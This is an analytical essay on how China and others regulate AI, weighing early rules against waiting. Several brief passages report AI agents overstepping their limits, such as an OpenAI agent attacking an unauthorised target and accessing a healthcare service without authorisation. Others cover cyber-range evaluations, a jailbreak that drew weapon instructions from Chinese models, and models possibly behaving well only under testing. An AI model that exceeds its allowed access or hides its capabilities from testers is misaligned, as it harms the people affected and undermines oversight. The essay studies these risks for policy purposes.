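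The timing is a fair reason to examine the company's motives, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. The cost objection can be met by exempting small developers. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, would require registration for AI systems that are above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity or used in specific sectors. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also pay for an audit. Thresholds work less well for rules on uses such as medicine, where a small company can do serious harm.

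Delay also deprives people of the technology's benefits. Xu Lei (2026) reports in *Experimentalist Governance* that a paediatric model from Beijing Children's Hospital and the company Baichuan diagnosed 82 per cent of cases correctly in tests, compared with an average of 78 per cent for attending physicians. If that difference held in practice, a hospital seeing 100,000 children a year would make about 4,000 fewer correct diagnoses for each year that a rule kept the model out. The gain from using the model would probably be larger where there are few doctors. Like the environmental Kuznets curve, the argument assumes that early growth pays for later protection.

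Poorer countries have the most to lose from falling behind. Yao says that they lack data centres, reliable power and engineers, and that the gap in AI is even harder to reverse than earlier digital divides. Irreversibility is therefore also an argument for letting development lead. But lighter safety rules would supply none of these resources, and a country with little money to develop AI also has little to repair any damage it causes. At the children's hospital, 82 per cent accuracy still means 18 wrong diagnoses in every hundred, and a few months of clinical trials would show whether doctors would catch those errors.

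The American government's main argument is about security. When asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Donald Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. His remarks appear in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times report that draws on Reuters. The reasoning is that a country that restrains its own laboratories doesn't restrain its rival's, so it accepts the same danger with less influence over it. This is a good argument against one country halting alone, but a much weaker one against testing requirements that take a few weeks or rules that both countries adopt. Xue notes that the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI during Trump's visit to China. The experts in the Global Times report add that winning the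 race would not protect the winner from a shared risk.

### Inclusive and prudent regulation

China has already let a digital industry grow before writing detailed rules for it. Its policy of "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎) gives new industries room to grow while officials watch for harm and correct it. Officials are supposed to leave an unfamiliar kind of business alone unless it crosses a basic line, such as fraud or danger to life, and to write detailed rules once they understand it. The State Council adopted the policy for internet platforms in 2019 guidance, but officials had already treated them leniently for years. Alipay, for example, began handling payments in 2004, and the central bank issued its first licences for such services in 2011.

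TC260 uses the same phrase for AI. In its framework, it promises an inclusive approach to research and "timely measures" against risks to national security, the public interest or individual rights. It doesn't say how officials should judge what is timely, and the experience with platforms shows why that matters.

The leniency ended in November 2020, when regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market listing. In April 2021 they fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4 per cent of its domestic sales in 2019, for making merchants sell only on its sites. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan for breaking data laws.

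People who favour light early rules can count China's internet industry as a success. China developed mobile payments and online shopping that much of the world envied, and the state then corrected the worst abuses within a couple of years. Alibaba paid its fine and stayed in business. No regulator in 2004 could have written sensible rules for an industry that hardly existed.

Critics can read the same events as "develop first, govern later". The regulator found that Alibaba had been restricting merchants since 2015, and the Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force since 2008, so officials left an existing rule unused for years. The results were worse in online lending between individuals, where the government let thousands of sites open before it regulated them properly. Many turned out to be frauds, and in mid-2020 lenders were still waiting for more than 800 billion yuan. When the government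 did step in, investors took more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies, partly because nobody could tell which business it would turn to next.

The critics have the stronger argument on cost, since steady enforcement of the 2008 law would have spared both the merchants and the investors. The defenders are right that the state kept its power to act, but the companies it had power over kept their offices, bank accounts and servers in China. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no regulator can recall the copies.

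### Waiting, small steps and private rules

Some opponents of early legislation would wait for evidence of harm, others would regulate in small steps as problems appear, and others would leave most rules to companies and technical communities. A government could accept any one of these positions and reject the rest, though people often treat them as the same.

Trump comes closest to simply waiting. According to Chen, he compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who raise scenarios that will not happen. Zhang Linghan (2026), *Progressive AI regulation*, offers a more careful version, commending China for regulating recommendation algorithms after concerns grew about manipulation and unfair competition. Regulators can target a harm once they can see it. Zhang also wants officials to keep revising the rules, which Trump's position doesn't require.

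China's environmental record is a serious problem for the argument for waiting, because officials had evidence of harm for decades before they acted on it effectively. Anyone who wants to wait for evidence should therefore say in advance what evidence would be enough. Some evidence already exists. China Daily mentions an OpenAI agent that attacked an unauthorised target on its own initiative, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

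Yao wants to act now by adjusting existing rules quickly and avoiding a single comprehensive law, an approach Yao calls "moving fast in small steps". For instance, nearly 800 models have gone through China's filing system for generative AI, and Yao would now ask whether that system needs reform. Yao also argues that clear rules can help innovation, because companies that know the limits face less uncertainty.

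Xu formalizes the stepwise approach as what he calls experimentalist governance. Regulators and companies run a limited trial, evaluate it, improve the rules and try again. The main tool is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised, fixed-term trial in which a company may depart from some existing rules. For example, a medical AI might recommend a treatment outside the standard guidelines under close monitoring, and doctors would add the treatment to the guidelines if it proved safe and effective. If a serious danger appeared, the supervisors would end the trial and remove the product.

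To encourage companies to take part, Xu would excuse them from liability for some unexpected failures if they filed a risk assessment beforehand, took the agreed precautions, and reported regularly under outside supervision. The exemption would not cover deliberate or grossly negligent harm. China's permits for partly self-driving cars already work somewhat like this. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two models for use on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing, within set speed limits.

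Xu acknowledges that companies may hide risks to reach the market sooner, that small firms may lack the money to join, and that a new version of the technology can make the results obsolete. He also accepts that some harms may take years to appear, after a short trial has ended. Still, his scheme puts safeguards in place before wide release, so it is closer to the three simultaneities than to "develop first, govern later".

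Columnist Zhou Shuchun's September essay in China Daily is close to this position. In its title he prefers a steering wheel to brakes, and he writes that the question is how to develop and govern AI effectively, rather than whether to. Steering suits problems that appear gradually. A driver has less time to turn at high speed, which is why Zeng Yi, in his interview in China Daily, would rather slow down a little. Regulating in small steps is sensible for chatbots and cars, but it offers little protection if people cannot correct the first serious failure.

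Jiang relies most on private rules. Jiang argues that officials understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved, and that new generations of technology arrive faster than legislation can pass. Various bodies published more than 200 sets of AI principles between 2016 and mid-2022, with little practical result. Jiang's alternative, "distributed governance", is a network of voluntary groups of companies, users and engineers, each with rules its members accept and technical tools to check compliance. Companies would join to protect their reputations and because users can easily switch to a competitor.

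The best example is Tencent's AI assistant Yuanbao. In early 2025 its user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable right to use whatever people uploaded or generated. After users protested, the company revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March, faster than any regulator would have done it. The revised terms left ownership with users and turned off the use of their data by default. According to Jiang, the government said nothing throughout.

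But Yuanbao's users could read the contract, whereas they can't check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The victims of such a weapon might also never have been customers. Jiang accepts much of this and thinks state rules are still necessary for severe harm, with stricter prevention in military and financial uses. Jiang also thinks the law should force companies to disclose how their systems work, because outsiders can't find out for themselves. Liu Yuanchun, president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, goes further. He said in September that society must give up the idea that spontaneous order will bring a soft landing, according to 央广网's *刘元春：为什么说AI治理的关口必须前移* (2026). Even if AI causes no catastrophe, he expects it to disrupt employment and widen inequality, and a company has little reason to write rules against harm to people who are not its users.

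## Where the two views part and what the evidence shows

Historical comparisons can mislead even when the resemblance is real. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University criticise the habit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. They argue that a sound analogy rests on how two things work. Nuclear weapons and AI both stood out from the other technologies of their day, but that is no reason to think the same controls would suit them. Bomb-makers need scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants that inspectors can watch, while AI developers share much of their work openly. They add that people often choose an analogy because it supports a policy they already want.

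The comparison with pollution is strongest on incentives. A factory or an AI company earns the revenue while outsiders bear much of the damage, so neither has enough reason to prevent it. But China's late and partial clean-up of its air depended on conditions that AI may not meet. Dirty air clears once emissions stop, instruments can measure it, engineers already knew how to filter it, and the country had decades to act.

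### Whether the harm can be undone

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can add a safeguard overnight, cut off a suspicious customer or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights, which are the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without outside monitoring and remove its safeguards with further training.

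In the summer of 2026 a Chinese developer released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It was the largest open model at the time, according to Chen and Gu (2026) in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes a cluster of expensive chips, which for now limits who can misuse it. If chips become cheaper, that limit will weaken, and copies that people have already downloaded will still be usable.

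The danger from a model can fade even if copies of it are permanent. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to attackers once the owners have fixed those flaws. It is harder to protect people against a new pathogen. Hosted models can also do lasting harm before anyone withdraws them. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, mentions an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to Australia's state healthcare service. A company can correct such an agent, but if the agent had leaked patients' records, correcting it would not make them private again.

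Su and Jia think that nuclear-style restrictions on AI would slow innovation and widen the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't. This is a fair objection to banning open models, but a weaker one to testing a model before its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can take the weights back afterward.

### Whether anyone can measure it

Air monitors measure fine particles in micrograms per cubic metre, the same unit in Beijing and London. AI testers, by contrast, have to build a situation and watch what a model does in it. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. Taking over one range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the steps on average,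 according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

That number is hard to translate into a level of danger. The network had no active defenders and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. Mythos Preview also failed a second range, built to test attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure is little evidence of whether it can attack the equipment itself.

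People also disagreed about what the scores implied. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. In August OpenAI wrote of its forthcoming Astra model that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Air-quality inspectors seldom face this kind of uncertainty about whether smog is present.

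Su and Jia describe the risk from AI as "shared ignorance" (共同无知). Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is, whereas with AI neither regulators nor developers can be sure what the danger is or where it is. This description is too sweeping for cyberattacks, which testers can stage and count. It fits loss of control much better, because a model capable of escaping human control might behave well during testing.

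### Whether a remedy exists

When the State Council set its deadline in 2005, Chinese power companies could buy sulphur scrubbers of a kind that foreign power stations had used for decades. AI developers have partial equivalents. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in a set of tests designed to trick it, up from 59 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

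The two kinds of filter fail differently, however. A scrubber that removes 91.5 per cent of the sulphur prevents most of the damage. An attacker whom a model refuses can rephrase the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or about 59 per cent. OpenAI makes repeated attempts harder by watching high-risk users more closely and refusing them a broader range of requests. Those measures work only while the company hosts the model.

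Much of the remedy for cyberattacks is well established and is up to the potential victims. AISI recommends regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, and expects AI to help defenders as well. But no developer has a proven remedy for losing control of a model more capable than its makers. This weakens the case for detailed early rules, because governments can't require companies to use a remedy that nobody has invented, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because cleaning up later would depend on the same remedy. Governments can still require tests, pay for research and stop a project if the results are bad enough.

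### How much time there is

China had about thirty-five years between Zhou Enlai's first warnings and the 2005 decision. AI cyber capability has advanced much faster. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In November GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median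 run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

The tests have limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network again had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results also concern only one kind of capability, so they are not evidence that loss of control will arrive at the same speed. Even so, testers spent five months building a test, and the next models reached the top of its range on first use. At that pace, a law that took as long as the European Union's AI Act could arrive several generations of models late.

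In a 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of an American environmental research institute, an energy researcher proposes climate change as a closer parallel to AI than smoke. Both climate change and AI could do irreversible damage worldwide. But the worst climate risks lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within years. The researcher admits to not knowing how likely those AI risks are, so the essay is not independent evidence that they are near. Its account of climate policy is more useful because it shows that knowledge was not enough, as with China's pollution. Researchers have worked out carbon prices and other remedies in detail, but the US federal government has not adopted many of them.

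### When waiting costs more

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that safety rules cost 10 if a government makes them now. If it waits, the rules cost only 6, because legislators know more and can aim better, but the technology does 2 of damage in the meantime. There is also a chance p that the delay causes a further loss L, which the early rules would have prevented. Acting now is cheaper if

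10 < 6 + 2 + p·L

which means that p·L must exceed 2. If L is 20, about the size of a bad but ordinary industrial failure on this scale, p has to be above 10 per cent. If L is 1,000, then p only has to be above 0.2 per cent.

Someone who puts L at 20 and p at 5 per cent expects a further loss of 1 and should wait. Someone who agrees about everything else but puts L at 1,000 and p at 1 per cent expects a loss of 10 and should act now. The Resources essay borrows a version of this argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who wrote in 2014 that a small chance of climate catastrophe could justify strong policies.

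The case for delay also depends on how much legislators would learn by waiting. If a few more years of learning would cut the cost of good rules to 3, the threshold for p·L rises from 2 to 5. If legislators would learn nothing, the later rules also cost 10, and delay is a mistake even when p is zero. AISI's results suggest that waiting alone yields little knowledge. The institute learned much between April and December because it spent the time building networks and testing models, and some of what it had learned in April was out of date by the end of the year.

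The example also assumes that early rules would certainly prevent the further loss. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of working, acting now would be cheaper than waiting only if p exceeded 2 per cent when L is 1,000, and could never be cheaper when L is 20.

A cheap early measure can be worthwhile even for someone who prefers to wait. Suppose the government postpones everything except a duty to test models and report the results, which costs 1 today. With L at 1,000, the benefit exceeds the cost if the duty lowers p by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The test results would also provide some of the knowledge that is supposed to justify waiting.

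### China's rules in sequence

Since 2022, China has regulated one use of AI after another rather than writing a complete law at the start or waiting for one. The dates of wide use in the table are approximate.

| Technology | Wide use in China | Rule in force | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Mid-2010s | 2022 | 6 years or more |
| Synthetic images, audio and video | 2019, with face-swapping apps | January 2023 | 3 years |
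| Generative AI services | 2023 | August 2023 | Less than a year |
| Detailed labelling of AI content | 2023 | 2025 | 2 years |
| Human-like companions | 2023 | 2026 | 3 years |

The rule on generative AI came closest to keeping pace. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes that officials drafted it, revised it heavily and brought it into force on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Baidu opened its Ernie chatbot to the general public two weeks after the rule took effect. The 2025 labelling measures were slower, but they extended a duty that dated from the rules on synthetic media.

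Carr concludes that China's system has developed in stages alongside the technology. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment, file information about their algorithms with the authorities and fix the faults they find. Carr argues that these checks do some of the work of the outside evaluators whom Dario Amodei wants inside American laboratories. In 2023, Matt Sheehan had already written for the Carnegie Endowment that China's rules were among the earliest and most detailed in the world.

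Other scholars doubted that the rules' detail made them strict. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argued that the rules gave the public little protection and mainly signalled support for the industry. Zhang warned that such leniency could cause regulators to fall behind and lead to accidents. China has since added the labelling measures and the rule on companions, so the paper is best read as a description of the system in 2024.

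The newer rules are still narrow. The companion rule applies to services that simulate a personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, according to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation. The rule forbids seven kinds of conduct and doesn't cover customer service, education or work assistants. The generative AI rule targets services and their content and leaves room for development of the models themselves, according to China Daily in April 2026. A company that trains a powerful model without offering it to the public therefore has far fewer duties.

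A general AI law could fill that gap, but China does not have one. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards a draft. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) still said that China "intends to accelerate legislation".

### Content control and severe accidents

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for anything from a chatbot's political answers to a machine that escapes human control. In July 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, examined what companies have to do to meet official demands for 安全. They must file every model with the internet regulator before they can legally launch it in China. Under a standard issued that March, developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 risks,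 with violations of "core socialist values" listed first.

When Colville asked three Chinese models in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two recited government policy instead of naming any. Pre-release control of AI is evidently possible, and it has not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. It resembles the three simultaneities in form, since the safeguard has to work before the service opens. But most of the effort goes into preventing forbidden speech, and a model can pass the political checks and still help someone make a weapon.

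Colville tested that as well, in late 2025. In a second article for the China Media Project, he reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave instructions for explosives, drugs and anthrax in response to a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked. These were a few informal trials on models that developers have since replaced, and it takes more than written instructions to make a working weapon. Still, Zhou Bowen's complaint in 2026 about guardrails added as an afterthought suggests that the problem extended beyond these two chatbots.

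Colville expects economic targets to override safety rules, as they overrode environmental ones in the 1990s and 2000s. The State Council wanted AI to reach 70 per cent of the economy and society within two years. One of his examples is Hello Auto, a new self-driving car company that planned to have 70,000 vehicles by 2027. One of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, although China already had standards for such vehicles.

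Two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment have been more hopeful. Sheehan argues that official uses of "AI safety" have begun to include the dangers that worry foreign researchers. Scott Singer found "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville replies that ten of those companies also helped to write the standard that puts political content first. Both sides can be right, because officials can start counting more dangers as safety problems long before they enforce rules against them.

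Official language now covers a wider range of AI risks. The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, covers highly autonomous systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It proposes continual testing, human oversight and ways to intervene in an emergency. That month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a "comprehensive security barrier" in an article that Hengesbaugh describes in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*.

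However, the framework is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Carr quotes a Carnegie analysis that presents it as a way to advance frontier safety without "heavy handed regulatory interventions". That analysis dates from October 2025 and describes the previous version, but the third version isn't binding either. On present evidence, China governs chatbots, synthetic media and AI companions more or less as they develop. For severe accidents, it has warnings and voluntary guidance, much as it had for pollution in the 1970s before the three simultaneities became legally binding.

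Binding duties would be hardest to add for open models. China has treated open release as a way to speed up its scientific development since its 2021 five-year plan, and in November 2025 Xi promised to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. The government could keep this policy and still require outside tests before a developer publishes the weights of its most capable models, so Colville goes too far in concluding that a reversal is now impossible. It would have to accept that some models would be released later and a few might not be released at all.
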